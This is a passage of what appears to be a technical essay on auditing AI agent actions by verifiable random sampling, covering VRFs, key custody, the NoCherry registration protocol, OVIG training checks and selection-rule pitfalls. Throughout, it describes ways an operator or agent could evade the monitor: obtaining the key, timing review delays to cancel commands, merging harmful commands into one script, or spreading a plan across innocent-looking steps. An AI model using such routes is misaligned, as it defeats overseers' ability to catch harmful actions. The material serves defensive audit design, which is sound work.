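A dishonest holder can ignore that instruction and produce many valid proofs for the same input by varying k. This is harmless because the output depends only on Γ, which is the same in every proof. Hashing the whole proof to get the output would bring back the weakness of the randomised signature.

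### Proofs for the unselected actions

In the running example, the key holder registers its public key before the day begins, and drand then publishes a beacon value for the day. The input for action i is the beacon value followed by the action's sequence number in the log. Treating the output as a number between 0 and 1, the rule is:

select action i if VRF(beacon value, i) < 0.02.

The threshold of 0.02 gives a review rate of 2%. The software can decide whether to select each action as soon as it has a number. Karamuk and colleagues offer a similar rule for public draws, which uses the beacon value as the key of a keyed hash. Everyone, including the party under audit, can compute the selection as soon as the beacon value appears, so the rule suits only a closed list.

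The principal needs a proof for every action, selected or not. Suppose the draw selects 412 actions and three of them are harmful. If the principal asks only for the proofs of selected actions, the key holder can submit 409 and omit the three harmful ones. All 409 proofs are valid, and the total looks normal because the number of selected actions typically varies by about 20 either way. If the principal asks for a proof for every action, the key holder must also prove that each unselected action's output was at least 0.02, and can't do so for the three harmful actions.

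At 80 bytes each, the proofs for 19,600 unselected actions take up about 1.6 megabytes, and a laptop can check them in under a minute. An operator whose agents took a billion actions a day would have to send about 80 gigabytes of proofs a day. *Key-Homomorphic and Aggregate Verifiable Random Functions* (Malavolta, 2024) constructs VRFs that compress many proofs into a fixed-size digest, but RFC 9381 doesn't include them.

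The proofs don't reveal the unselected actions, because the inputs contain only a public value and a number. Goldberg and colleagues warn that a VRF proof can reveal its input, since anyone with the proof and the public key can test guesses until one verifies. If the input were the text of a command, the principal could test likely commands against the proofs of actions that the operator wanted to keep private.

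If each key serves for only one day, a simpler option is for the holder to publish the 32-byte private key after the log closes, so that the principal can recompute the whole selection. An ordinary keyed hash would then work just as well, provided the holder committed to the key that morning. A VRF is worth the extra complexity if someone needs a proof before the key expires. For example, if the monitor halts a team's agent at 11 a.m. for a review, the team may want proof that a random draw picked that action. Publishing the key at that point would reveal the selection for the rest of the day.

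### Who holds the key

An operator that holds a VRF's private key can compute the whole day's selection as soon as the beacon value appears. It can then keep harmful actions off the selected numbers by inserting harmless file reads, as it could with a seed of its own, and all the proofs will still be valid. An agent that finds the key on the operator's systems can do the same. Using a new beacon value after every action would prevent these predictions, but the operator would still know at once which actions the monitor was about to read. An operator's statement that it uses a VRF therefore gives the principal little assurance unless the principal also knows who holds the key.

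The monitor is a more natural holder of the key, because it has to know which actions to review. But it depends on the operator for funding and might tell the operator which actions are selected. Such a leak would not show in the proofs. It could also happen by accident if the monitor runs on the operator's machines. Goldberg and colleagues caution against side channels, such as variations in running time, through which software can leak its key. If the monitor is an AI model, a separate program should hold the key and pass on only the actions to review, so that nobody can prompt the model to reveal the key.

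An external principal that holds the key has little reason to warn the operator, but it has to be available all day. In the running example, the agents take an action about every four seconds, so an hour's outage would leave more than 800 actions without a decision. If the monitor reviews actions after they have happened, the outage only delays review, but if the monitor has to approve actions before they run, the agents must either wait or go ahead unchecked.

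Splitting the key avoids giving any one party control. In the toy example, the monitor could hold 2 and the principal 3, which add up to the private key of 5. For H = 7, the monitor computes 2 × 7 = 14, which is 1 modulo 13, and the principal computes 3 × 7 = 21, which is 8. Their sum is 9, the same Γ as before. Each party can prove its own part with an ordinary 80-byte proof.

The principal should send its part for an action only after it has received a hash of that action's log entry. The monitor then learns about each selection just in time for the review, so it never has a list of future selections to leak. The principal can't predict the selection alone either, so someone who breaks into its server learns nothing useful. This seems the best arrangement for a monitor that works during the day, but RFC 9381 doesn't specify a split-key version, and cryptographers would have to examine the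 design before anyone relied on it.

Either party could still halt the draw by refusing to take part. A threshold scheme in which any two of three holders can evaluate the function would still work if one were lost, but any two could also collude. Such systems already run on a large scale. *Secure random number generator for Flow's smart contracts* describes how the participants who agree on Flow's blocks also jointly run a random beacon based on a VRF.

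### Dishonest keys, missing proofs and adjustable inputs

Uniqueness ties the holder to one function only after it has published a public key. Before that, it can generate as many keys as it likes and choose among them. If the input were just the action number, the holder could search for a key that selected none of the actions in a particular block. At a 2% sampling rate, a given key skips a block of 200 actions with probability 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the holder would need to try only about 57 keys on average. Including the beacon value in the input prevents this search if the value appears after the holder has registered its key. The principal must also accept only one key per log, because otherwise the holder could register many keys and later present the one that suited it.

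The holder could also build a key that skews the outputs. Giunta and Stewart (2024) warn that the 1999 definition allows such keys, which could give a cheat an unfair advantage in a blockchain's elections. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues (2025), in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, also find that the definition can't guarantee fairness when participants choose their keys maliciously.

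In the elliptic-curve VRF, eight points on the curve edwards25519 would, if used as public keys, give the same output for every input, so the rule would select either all the actions or none. RFC 9381 has an optional check that rejects these points, which an audit should require. With the check in place, even a malicious key can't make the outputs predictable before the beacon value is published, but the RSA version lacks this protection.

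A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key and predict which actions will be selected. *Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions from Generic Assumptions* (Brandt, 2025) constructs VRFs that resist biased keys and would plausibly also withstand quantum computers. Auditors can probably use elliptic-curve VRFs until these mature, because predicting the selection is useful only while the agents are still working. Someone who recovered a 2026 key in 2040 would learn only which actions the monitor had reviewed in 2026.

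The holder of a sound key can withhold an output but can't change it. If the proof for action 7,001 is missing, the principal should assume that the action was selected for review and failed. If the principal instead assumed that the action wasn't selected, the holder could keep any action out of review by withholding its proof.

Uniqueness makes server faults less dangerous than in a two-party coin flip, where a restart means a new draw. After a VRF server restarts, the same key and input still give the same output. The key holder gets a new draw only if the restart brings a new key or beacon value, so the published rule should forbid changing either while the log is open.

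The input must also be something that neither the operator nor the agent can adjust. Flow Foundation's *Advantages of Random Beacon (Threshold signature) over block hash* warns that whoever composes a message can make several versions and release only the favourable ones. If the input contained the text of the command, an operator with the key could add a space to any command that was about to be selected, changing the result of the draw. An agent without the key couldn't predict the effect of such a change, but it could safely repeat any command that had already escaped review, because the same input always gives the same output. Using a sequence number as the input prevents this, because sequence numbers don't repeat and each attempt therefore gets a new draw.

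Splitting the key doesn't remove this problem. Flow Foundation's *Colluding consensus nodes can bias the randomness in the main chain* describes an attack on Flow's jointly produced randomness, in which colluding nodes bias the result by choosing which version of the chain to extend. The proposed fix is to derive the randomness from a block that is already final. For an agent log, this means a component outside the operator's control should assign the sequence number, and the entry should be final before anyone evaluates the function.

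### Delays and other clues

An agent may be able to tell which actions are under review without knowing the key. Suppose the monitor holds each selected action for eight seconds for review and lets the others through immediately. The agent can identify the selected actions by timing them. This doesn't help it predict the next selection, but it may be able to react to the current one. If the agent can cancel a pending action, it can submit a harmful command, wait one second, and withdraw the command if it hasn't run yet. All the harmful commands that run will then be unreviewed, and every VRF proof will still be valid.

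To prevent this, the log should record each action when the agent submits it, and the monitor should finish the review even if the agent cancels. Holding every action for eight seconds would hide which ones were selected, but with 20,000 actions a day, the agents would wait a total of 44 hours, compared with 53 minutes if the monitor holds only 400. Reviewing actions after they run causes no delay, but it can't prevent the harm.

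The operator has other clues to the selection because it supplies the monitor's inputs and computing budget. If the monitor requests full records only for the selected actions, the operator can see which ones were selected. A burst of computing by the monitor just after action 7,001 may also reveal that the action was selected. If immediate review isn't necessary, the monitor can avoid both problems by receiving a copy of every record and reviewing the selected ones in batches at fixed times.

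### Algorand and Flow

Blockchains have used secret but provable selection for years. In Algorand, committees of randomly chosen participants vote on new blocks. NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) explains how the selection works. Each node uses its own private key to evaluate a VRF on an input taken from the current state of the chain. The output and the node's stake in the currency determine whether the node belongs to the committee. The node reveals its proof when it votes, so until then an attacker doesn't know which nodes to bribe or disable.

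Algorand does not need proofs from nodes outside the committee, because a node that conceals its membership mostly gives up its own vote. But in an audit, a key holder that conceals a selection could spare the operator a damaging finding, so the principal has to require proofs of non-selection.

Flow's original design is closer to an audit, because it randomly decided who checks what. *Flow* (Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a few powerful nodes carry out each block's computation and divide it into chunks for many weaker nodes to check. Each checking node signs the result, hashes its signature to get a seed, and uses the seed to shuffle the chunks and pick its share. This requires a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, such as BLS, which the paper suggests.

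With 1,000 checking nodes and 1,000 chunks, each node would check 42 chunks, and an average of 42 nodes would check each chunk. Hentschel and colleagues prove that the probability of an error getting through is at most about

Ξ × (1 − η)^N,

where Ξ is the number of chunks, η is the share of the chunks that each node checks, and N is the number of honest checking nodes. With 667 honest nodes and a share of 4.2%, the probability is below one in a billion. With a share of 3.2%, it is below one in a million.

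A corrupt computing node might have accomplices among the checkers and know which chunks they will pick, but it gains nothing by putting an error in those chunks, because the honest nodes choose independently with their own keys. An audit of AI agents could copy this by giving two monitors separate keys and having each review 1% of the actions. If both recognised every harmful action they saw, they would have a 33% chance of catching at least one of the day's 20, the same as a single monitor reviewing 2%. If one of the two leaked its selection to the operator, the other would still have an 18% chance, whereas a single monitor that leaked its selection would have no chance.

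Flow later made the assignment of checkers public. Flow's *chunks* (2026), the documentation for a February 2026 version of its node software, describes an algorithm that uses randomness from the next block to assign a set number of checking nodes to each chunk. This gives every chunk its full number of checkers, which self-selection does only on average. But anyone can compute the assignment, so a corrupt computing node could find out who will check which chunk. Flow may be able to accept this because several nodes check every chunk, but an audit that reviews 2% of actions can't, because most actions have no checker.

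## Fixing one list before the draw

A monitor that reviews actions after the agents have finished work can use a public seed, which is hard to predict or influence. An operator that wants to keep bad actions out of the sample would therefore do better to manipulate the list. To address this, the third premise is that the operator fixed one list before the seed existed and that only one draw counted.

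Once the operator knows the seed, it can add or delete harmless entries so that a harmful action no longer falls on a selected number. Rescorla's design for tax audits forbids even honest corrections after the seed is known, and a 2006 dispute shows why.

### An ineligible volunteer

In August 2006, the IETF drew ten volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders. The committee's chair, Lange (2006), used a numbered list of 69 names and took the seed from the trading volumes of twelve shares on 15 August. Two mistakes then came to light, and Lange (2006) acknowledged both in *NomCom 2006/07*. The list had come out later than the rules recommended, and it included a member of the Internet Architecture Board, whose members may not serve. The draw did not select that person.

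Deleting the name afterwards would have changed most of the selection. The selection program divides a random number by the number of people left on the list and uses the remainder to find a position, so a shorter list gives different remainders. With the same trading volumes and the other 68 names, the program keeps only two of the original ten people. Lange instead deleted the name and drew again using trading volumes from 31 August, and the second published result also kept only two of the ten.

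Someone who had seen the first result could therefore have chosen among three committees: the original one, the one from the shortened list, and whatever a fresh draw produced. *RE: Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006), a message to the IETF's mailing list, points out that deleting a name gives the person who compiles the list a choice of two outcomes, and that 20 ineligible names would give considerable control. If each of the 20 could be on or off the list, about a million lists would be possible. Lange had restarted the draw to remove doubt, but another member, John Leslie, objected in *Re: NomCom 2006/07* (2006) that a restart would inevitably make people suspect that someone disliked the first result.

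The IETF's own guidance, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), advises leaving doubtful names on the list and never renumbering it. If the draw selects someone ineligible, the organisers skip that person and take the next one. In 2006, this rule would have left all ten volunteers in place.

The same rule suits an agent log. If the operator discovers after the draw that entry 3,112 is a duplicate, the entry keeps its number and the operator adds a note. The monitor should still see the entry if it is selected, because otherwise the operator could skip a selected entry by calling it a mistake.

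### A seed computed from the list

An operator could use a hash of the finished list as the seed. The seed then can't exist before the list does, the operator doesn't have to wait for anyone, and an outsider can recompute the seed.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses this technique to check hardware benchmark results. A quick test with random numbers can expose a wrong answer to a large matrix multiplication, but a producer that knows the numbers beforehand can make a wrong answer pass. The paper therefore derives the numbers from a hash of the claimed answer. This can work when a wrong answer has a tiny chance of passing, because the producer would have to try an enormous number of wrong answers to find one that does.

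An audit sample offers much weaker protection against repeated attempts. The operator can change the salt of one entry, recompute the root and look at the new sample in well under a second. In the running example, two samples in three contain nothing harmful. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on checking a language model's computation, makes the general point that hashing a record makes the challenge reproducible but not unpredictable to whoever writes the record. The seed has to include an outside value generated after the list is final, such as a drand value.

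### Several lists and one seed

An operator can redraw the sample even when it has to wait for the beacon. Before the named round, it registers five versions of the day's list. All five contain the same 20,000 actions but differ in one salt, so each has a different root. Since the seed combines the root with the beacon value, each version produces a different sample. The operator then shows the principal a version whose sample contains nothing harmful and hides the other four.

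Karamuk and colleagues give the formula. If a single draw catches the operator with probability P, and it makes g independent draws in secret, its chance of escaping is

1 − P^g.

P is 0.33 in the running example, so five draws raise the chance of escaping from 0.67 to 0.996. Redrawing is less likely to hide widespread harm. With 100 harmful actions instead of 20, five draws raise the chance of escaping from 0.13 to 0.51. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, the draw selects 100 of 1,000 items. Five attempts raise the chance of hiding ten bad items from 0.35 to 0.88, but the chance of hiding fifty rises only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

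The penalty needed to deter cheating also rises steeply. If a cheat cares only about its average gain, a 33% chance of detection requires a penalty of about twice what it gains by escaping detection. With five hidden draws, the penalty must be about 245 times that gain.

Leaving the root out of the seed would stop a new salt from changing the sample, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the operator could still register the actions in five different orders.

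Timestamps alone don't solve this problem either. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that seals batches of an agent's log with signed timestamps, including a type that EU law presumes to be intact. Such a timestamp shows that a list existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only list. A timestamping service will stamp five different lists, and it has no reason to tell the principal about the others.

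Someone therefore has to make sure that only one list counts. *Seal, Then Sample* proposes a service that accepts exactly one list of commitments per session before any challenge is available. It also warns that an operator that can choose among past beacon rounds has the same advantage as one with several lists. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced fine-tuning of language models, uses the first drand value after the auditor acknowledges the provider's sealed record. Its guarantee also holds only if the provider cannot choose among several seals or rounds. Its tests used locally generated random numbers, so they did not cover the beacon's timing.

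### NoCherry

Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to stop this kind of redrawing with private AI test sets. If a test set's owner publishes the questions, they may end up in training data, but nobody else can judge the quality of questions that stay secret. The owner can instead reveal a sample, as long as others can confirm that the owner didn't choose it.

The protocol has six steps:

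1. The data holder hashes each item with its own 32-byte salt and puts the results in a list.
2. It signs the list, together with the share of items to reveal, a name for the list and the number of the current drand round, called the *anchor round*.
3. It sends the signed list to several registration servers, which independent organisations run. Each server records the arrival time by its own clock.
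4. The drand value two rounds after the anchor determines the sample.
5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the list, the arrival time, the drand value and the selected items.
6. The data holder reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone can check these against the receipts offline, even years after the servers have shut down. An item that the holder fails to reveal counts as failed.

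The anchor round keeps the servers in agreement without their having to communicate. If each server used the next drand value after it received the list, two servers could draw different samples from the same list when one received it just before a new value and the other just after.

Suppose the anchor round's value appeared at 12:00:00 and the holder signs the list a second later. The value that determines the sample will appear two rounds later, at 12:00:06. A server accepts the list only before 12:00:05 by its own clock, which leaves one second for clock errors. The list therefore has four seconds to reach every server. A server that receives it later must refuse it and can't use a later drand value instead.

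Each list has a name to prevent redrawing, which the anchor can't do because five versions of a list can all have the same anchor. The name consists of the holder's public key, the name of a series and a sequence number. For an agent log, the series and number might stand for "agent actions, 3 December". Each server accepts only one list under a given name and keeps the name reserved even after deleting the list. The external principal decides in advance which name and which servers count, and requires a receipt for the same list from every server. As long as one of the servers is honest, only one list can collect all the receipts. If the operator sends one version to two servers and another to the third, neither version is valid.

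### Abandoned draws

The operator can still try to discard a bad draw. It can compute the sample as soon as the drand value appears, before the principal has seen any receipts. If the sample contains a harmful action, the operator can claim that one of the servers never responded and ask to start again under a new name.

In NoCherry, the principal asks the servers directly after the draw. Each server provides a signed list of the names it has registered, along with any list registered under the agreed name. If any server has a list that the operator signed under that name, the operator has to complete the audit with that list or fail. If two servers have different lists under the name, the audit fails. The principal allows a new name only if every server answers and none has registered the old one. A dishonest server can't frame the operator, because the principal ignores any list without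 the operator's signature.

Under this strict rule, even an honest operator fails the audit if one server breaks down. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later drand round, which gives the operator more time to reach every server.

### Tests and limits

The researchers tested the timing with three servers on a local test system and the live drand beacon. They delayed the list's arrival at some servers by up to three seconds. In 420 trials without an anchor, the servers used different drand values in 211, and the samples also differed in 208 of those. In 630 trials with an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and no two accepting servers disagreed. Most refusals were intentional, because the researchers had held back 420 of the lists for one to six seconds after choosing the anchor.

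The servers accepted 97% of submissions when the data holder submitted immediately and used its own clock to help choose the anchor, but 70% when it relied on the latest round reported by a public relay, which often lags. An audit needs a receipt from every server, however, and 126 of the 140 trials with clock anchors (90%) produced a full set. All the failures occurred when the list reached the last server 2.5 to 3 seconds after the first.

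Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A laptop can commit to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds, and the list takes about 67 bytes per item, or 1.3 megabytes for the running example's 20,000 actions.

NoCherry's guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The hash function, the keyed hash that selects the sample and the signature scheme are secure.
- Too few drand nodes collude to compute values early.
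- At least one required server reports arrival times honestly and has a clock accurate to within a second.
- That server also enforces the rule of one list per name and publishes complete records.

Karamuk and colleagues only sketch arguments for the guarantees, without full proofs, and nobody has used the current version in production. Their tests didn't cover long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart. If all the required servers collude with the data holder, they can backdate a list, and the receipts will look normal. New keys are free, so a data holder that can appear under several identities can draw several times. An AI company is easier to hold to one identity, because its contract with the principal can specify a single key.

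An external principal can also run one of the servers itself, so it knows that at least one is honest. Other people still have to trust the principal's server or another one. The signed receipt also protects the operator, because the principal can't later claim that the list arrived late.

### Sampling a training run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of steps to check AI training. A company that pays a provider to train a model can't easily see whether the provider skipped some of the work or planted a hidden behaviour. The provider therefore saves the training state at regular intervals. At the end, it posts two Merkle roots to a blockchain, one for the final model and one for all the saved states. The protocol hashes both roots with a random value that appears later, and the result determines which intervals to check. A committee repeats the training in those intervals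 and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences between types of chip.

In an example from Su and colleagues, a training run of one million steps has 500 intervals, and the committee checks 25 of them, or 5%. This adds 14.3% to the computing needed for training. To test the comparison, they tampered with 200 out of 1,000 intervals in several ways, on four models. When they checked all 1,000, the method rejected every altered interval and no unaltered ones. This did not test the draw. A provider that tampered with one of 500 intervals would escape a 5% sample 95% of the time.

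OVIG makes up for this with a deposit, which the provider loses if any checked interval fails. The deposit can deter cheating only if the chance of catching a cheat is higher than the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, which Su and colleagues put at 0.5%. If the provider could post two slightly different sets of saved states and keep the better draw, its chance of getting caught for one bad interval would fall from 5% to 0.25%, too low for any deposit to deter cheating. The paper assumes that the provider can't change a posted commitment, but it doesn't rule out posting several, so the contract should accept only one per training run.

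The random value can come from a beacon or from the hash of a later block. The hash is probably less safe, because the block's producer may be able to discard the block.

A training run is much easier to audit than an agent in one respect. The provider can't leave an interval off the list, because the parties agree on the number of steps beforehand and each interval begins from the saved state where the last one ended. By contrast, nobody knows in advance how many actions an agent will take, and its log may never reach a natural end.

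### Dividing a continuous log

An operator whose agents work around the clock has to divide the log into batches, each with its own name and draw. In the running example, a daily batch contains 20,000 actions, and an action may wait up to 24 hours for its draw. An hourly batch contains about 833 actions, the draw selects about 17 of them, and no action waits more than an hour. Hourly draws let reviewers find problems sooner, but they also give the operator 24 chances a day to claim a fault, and they help a patient agent that continues with a harmful plan only while its earlier steps escape review.

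The operator can fix its entries before the draw by sending the principal the latest value of a hash chain every few minutes, while still drawing once a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root after a set number of actions. If an operator publishes two roots with the same batch number, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour. At the running example's pace, a root for every 100 actions would leave the operator about seven minutes to rewrite an entry. A root for every ten actions would cut this to 43 seconds, and publishing the roots on the cheaper type of blockchain the researchers priced would cost $4.59 a day. An operator can also delay publishing on purpose, so someone has to watch for gaps.

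The rule of one list per name is still needed with these frequent roots, because one new salt in the last few minutes of the day changes the day's root and produces a new sample.

### Late entries and wrong clocks

Some entries will miss the deadline, for example because an agent was working on a laptop without a connection. Eastlake's (2023) draft revision of the IETF's selection procedure would automatically turn away volunteers who complain too late about being left off the list, even if the delay wasn't their fault. An agent log needs a different rule, because if late actions never entered a draw, an operator could keep an action from being reviewed by logging it late.

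If the operator could add late entries to a list after the seed is public, it could first check whether the draw would select them. Late entries should go into the next batch, with a note of when each action happened. The operator should also report how many there were. If there are only a few dozen, the monitor can review all of them, so that the operator gains nothing by submitting them late.

*ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006), a blog post about the IETF dispute, proposed another solution. Each volunteer would get a score computed from the seed and their email address, and the ten with the highest scores would be selected. Adding a name late wouldn't change anyone else's score. This would work for an agent log, with each action's number replacing the email address, if a component outside the operator's control had assigned the numbers before the seed appeared. Otherwise the operator could control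 the scores by choosing the numbers after seeing the seed.

The operator can also reserve a place on the list for an action whose record hasn't arrived yet. If the draw selects that place and the operator can't produce a record that matches the commitment, the action counts as failed.

Clock errors matter much less in a daily audit than in NoCherry, where everything happens within a few seconds. If the operator registers the list by ten past midnight and the draw uses a drand value from one o'clock, a clock that is several minutes wrong does no harm. The batch should end at a sequence number rather than a time, because agents' computers may disagree about when midnight was. Otherwise, the operator could choose which day's batch includes an action taken around midnight.

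The operator can also copy the latest drand value into the log every minute. A link in the hash chain that includes this value must have been made after drand published it, and a link that the principal has received must have been made before it arrived. Together, these limits show roughly when the operator wrote each part of the log. Karamuk and colleagues suggest a similar addition to NoCherry as future work.

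### Outages

How much an outage helps the operator depends on when it happens. If the connection fails before any server has received the list, the operator has no draw to abandon. It can register the list when the connection returns and use a later drand round. The main risk is that the operator had more time to edit the log, but the hash-chain values it has already sent limit what it can change.

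If only one server is unavailable, the operator can keep resending the same list until shortly before the draw. The root stays the same, so this doesn't create a second draw. If drand itself is late, everyone can wait, because each round has only one possible value.

An outage after the draw should never lead to a redraw. If the operator says it cannot open some of the selected entries because of a disk failure, those entries count as harmful, even if this is true.

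Honest operators will sometimes fail under these rules. If an audit needs receipts from three servers, and each is unavailable for the whole registration period on 1% of days, about eleven audits a year will fail. The parties could instead use four servers and require receipts from any three. Audits would then fail about once every four or five years. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, so a single dishonest server couldn't help the operator get two lists accepted. But the parties would have to trust that no more than one server is dishonest, whereas NoCherry's rule works as long as one required server is honest.

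## The selection rule and the review rate

Once the operator has fixed one list and the seed has appeared, the principal still has to confirm the fourth premise, that the monitor received the actions the announced rule selects. Checking this is mostly arithmetic. But the rule also determines what counts as one action, which actions are more likely to be reviewed, and how many reviews there are in total. An operator could use any of these to weaken an otherwise honest draw.

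### Two ways to draw

A *threshold rule* makes a separate decision on each action. Karamuk and colleagues use the drand value as the key of a keyed hash, HMAC, and compute a 64-bit number v for each action:

v = HMAC(drand value; hash of the signed list, commitment to the action)

select the action if v < review rate × 2^64.

For example, with ten actions, a review rate of 30% and numbers from 0 to 99, the rule selects any action with a number below 30. If the numbers are 83, 7, 45, 91, 62, 19, 38, 74, 30 and 55, it selects actions 2 and 6. It doesn't select action 9, whose number is exactly 30, but a program that tested for "30 or less" would. This draw selects two actions, although 30% of ten is three.

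A *shuffle rule* selects an exact number. The usual algorithm is the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which can stop as soon as the sample is large enough. To select three of the ten actions:

1. Draw a position from 1 to 10. It is 7, so swap the actions in positions 1 and 7.
2. Draw a position from 2 to 10. It is 4, so swap the actions in positions 2 and 4.
3. Draw a position from 3 to 10. It is 7 again, but position 7 now holds action 1, so action 1 moves to position 3.

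The sample is actions 7, 4 and 1, which now hold the first three positions. Karamuk and colleagues compute a seed as HMAC(drand value; hash of the signed list), then compute each position from HMAC(seed; counter), raising the counter by one each time.

Both rules have a 33% chance of selecting at least one of the day's 20 harmful actions. They differ more on short lists. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, half of 100 items are bad and the rate is 1%. The shuffle always selects one item, so it finds a bad one half the time. The threshold rule finds one 39.5% of the time, because more than a third of its draws select nothing. The shuffle makes the number of reviews easy to plan for, but it needs a finished list. A threshold rule can run while the log is still growing if its input leaves out the hash of the list, as in the VRF version.

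The hash of the list keeps draws from different logs independent. Without it, a shuffle would select the same 400 positions from every 20,000-action log that used that evening's drand value. If agents in ten logs each took a harmful step as action 7,000, there would be a 98% chance that none of the ten would be selected for review, compared with 82% if the draws were independent.

The threshold rule also has a weakness, because two entries with the same commitment get the same number and are therefore selected or skipped together. An operator that reused one salt for 20 identical harmful commands could cut the chance of catching at least one from 33% to 2%. The principal should reject lists with repeated commitments, or require each entry to include its sequence number.

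### Getting the same sample twice

The shuffle needs random numbers in ranges such as 1 to 20,000, while a hash produces numbers in a range whose size is a power of two. *Fast Random Integer Generation in an Interval* (2018) describes the obvious conversion, dividing and keeping the remainder, as common but biased. For example, if a program draws a random number from 0 to 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by ten, 10 to 15 become 0 to 5, so 0 to 5 come up twice as often as 6 to 9. *Rejection sampling* removes this modulo bias by discarding any draw from 10 to 15 and drawing again.

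*Random problems with R* (Ottoboni and Stark, 2018) describes a related bias that went unnoticed for years in R, a widely used language for statistics. To pick an item from a list, R multiplied a random fraction by the list's length and rounded down, but the fraction could take only about four billion values, which don't divide evenly among the items. In a list of a million items, the most likely item was at most 1.0004 times as likely to be picked as the least likely one. In lists of about two billion, the ratio could approach 2.

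For a daily agent log, modulo bias is a minor problem. With 16-bit random numbers, about the first 5,500 of the 20,000 actions would be a third more likely to be selected than the rest. An operator that kept all 20 harmful actions out of that group would reduce the chance of detection from 33% to about 31%. With 64-bit numbers, the bias is too small to measure. Rejection sampling is still worthwhile because it adds almost no work.

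A bigger problem is that two correct programs can draw different samples from the same seed. *Randompack* (2026), a library for reproducible random numbers, lists many languages and libraries that have adopted a fast rejection method based on multiplication. That method and the remainder method with rejection are both unbiased, but their samples generally differ. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, once left the details of a sampling rule unspecified. According to its *TraceState*, different versions of the software could then make different decisions on the same input.

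The format of the data matters just as much, because changing one character gives a completely different hash. JSON, a common format for logs, lets a program write the same fields in any order and the same number in several ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store agent actions in a binary format that allows only one way to write each record. Eastlake's 2024 draft revision of the IETF's selection procedure specifies how to write each lottery number (.420 becomes 0.42, and 7.0 becomes "7." with a final period). It also requires sorting the numbers, because newspapers sometimes print them in the order drawn. But the draft's table of examples shows 42 without the final period that its rule requires, so anyone who copied the table would get a different sample from someone who followed the rule.

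If the operator can settle such a detail after the seed is known, it can choose between two samples, which helps it as much as drawing again would. The operator should therefore publish the code, the data formats and a worked example before the seed exists. Eastlake did this in the IETF's 2004 guidance, which shows a complete draw of ten people from 25, including every intermediate hash, so that others could test their own programs. Karamuk and colleagues went further and confirmed that a second, independent program gave the same results on random inputs.

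A mathematical proof of the code can rule out some errors, but not all. *Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny* (2025) presents a shuffle with a machine-checked proof, but the proof relies on the assumption that the random numbers are good.

### What to draw: actions, runs or windows

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that an agent does harm through a sequence of actions rather than a single one. Suppose an agent copies a password file to a temporary folder, compresses it, renames the archive, adds the folder to a backup job and starts the backup, which goes to an outside server. Each step is routine, and a reviewer who saw only one would probably approve it.

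The monitor could instead review whole runs, or review each selected action together with its neighbours. To compare these options, suppose the day's 20,000 actions come from 200 runs of 100 actions each, and the monitor can read 400 actions. In the middle two columns of the table, the monitor recognises any harmful action it reads. In the last column, it must read all five consecutive steps of the password theft to recognise it.

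| What the monitor reads | Catches at least one of 20 harmful actions in 20 different runs | Catches at least one of 20 harmful actions in a row in one run | Sees the whole five-step theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 single actions | 33% | 33% | About 3 in a billion |
| 4 whole runs | 35% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 actions, each with 19 neighbours | 33% | 4% | 1.6% |

Sampling single actions is much better for finding an agent that misbehaves repeatedly in one run, but it is almost useless against a harmful plan made of steps that each look innocent. Sampling windows of neighbouring actions fails if the agent spreads its plan over more than 20 actions. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of harm to expect, a principal could reasonably split the review budget evenly between single actions and whole runs.

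OpenTelemetry can keep or drop all the records from one request together. It gives them the same random number, and every component compares that number with a threshold. An agent log could do the same by computing one number per run.

Some harm may extend over many runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff at AI companies understand the research their AI systems produce. Its unit of audit is a "contribution", such as a new dataset or a change to a training method, defined by its purpose and effect rather than its size. One contribution can involve hundreds of agent runs. This unit probably matches real projects better than any count of actions, but someone has to judge where a contribution begins and ends. If that person works for the operator, the operator has another way to influence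 what is selected for review.

An agent can lower the chance that its actions are selected by merging them. If it runs five harmful commands separately, the chance that a 2% draw selects at least one is 9.6%. If it puts them in a script that the log records as one action, the chance is 2%. To prevent this, the log could record every command the script runs, or the rule could give a script with k commands a selection probability of 1 − 0.98^k. Ottoboni and colleagues mention a similar method for elections, in which the chance of auditing a batch of ballots depends on how much error it could contain.

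Splitting harmless work can have the same effect as merging harmful work. If the draw always selects 400 actions, an operator can add 20,000 pointless file reads and reduce the chance of catching one of the 20 harmful actions from 33% to 18%. With a fixed rate of 2%, the chance stays at 33% and the operator has to pay for 400 more reviews. If the monitor reviews four runs a day, the operator could cut each of the 199 harmless runs into ten pieces, which would reduce the harmful run's chance of selection from 2% to 0.2%. The published rule should therefore define a unit that the operator can't adjust, for example by dividing each agent's log into blocks of 100 actions regardless of where its runs begin and end.

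### Higher rates for riskier actions

Reviewing a file edit as often as a payment wastes reviews. Suppose the operator's software labels 1,000 of the day's actions as high-risk and the other 19,000 as low-risk. The monitor can keep the total at 400 reviews by reviewing 200 actions from each class, which is 20% of the high-risk actions and about 1% of the low-risk ones.

| Where the 20 harmful actions are | Chance of selecting at least one |
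|---|---|
| 15 high-risk, 5 low-risk | 97% |
| 1 high-risk, 19 low-risk (no better than random labels) | 35% |
| All low-risk | 19% |
| Any of these, with a uniform rate of 2% | 33% |

Good labels are extremely valuable, and useless ones do no harm. But labels that are wrong about exactly the harmful actions reduce the chance from 33% to 19%. (The results also need weighting before anyone combines the two classes.)

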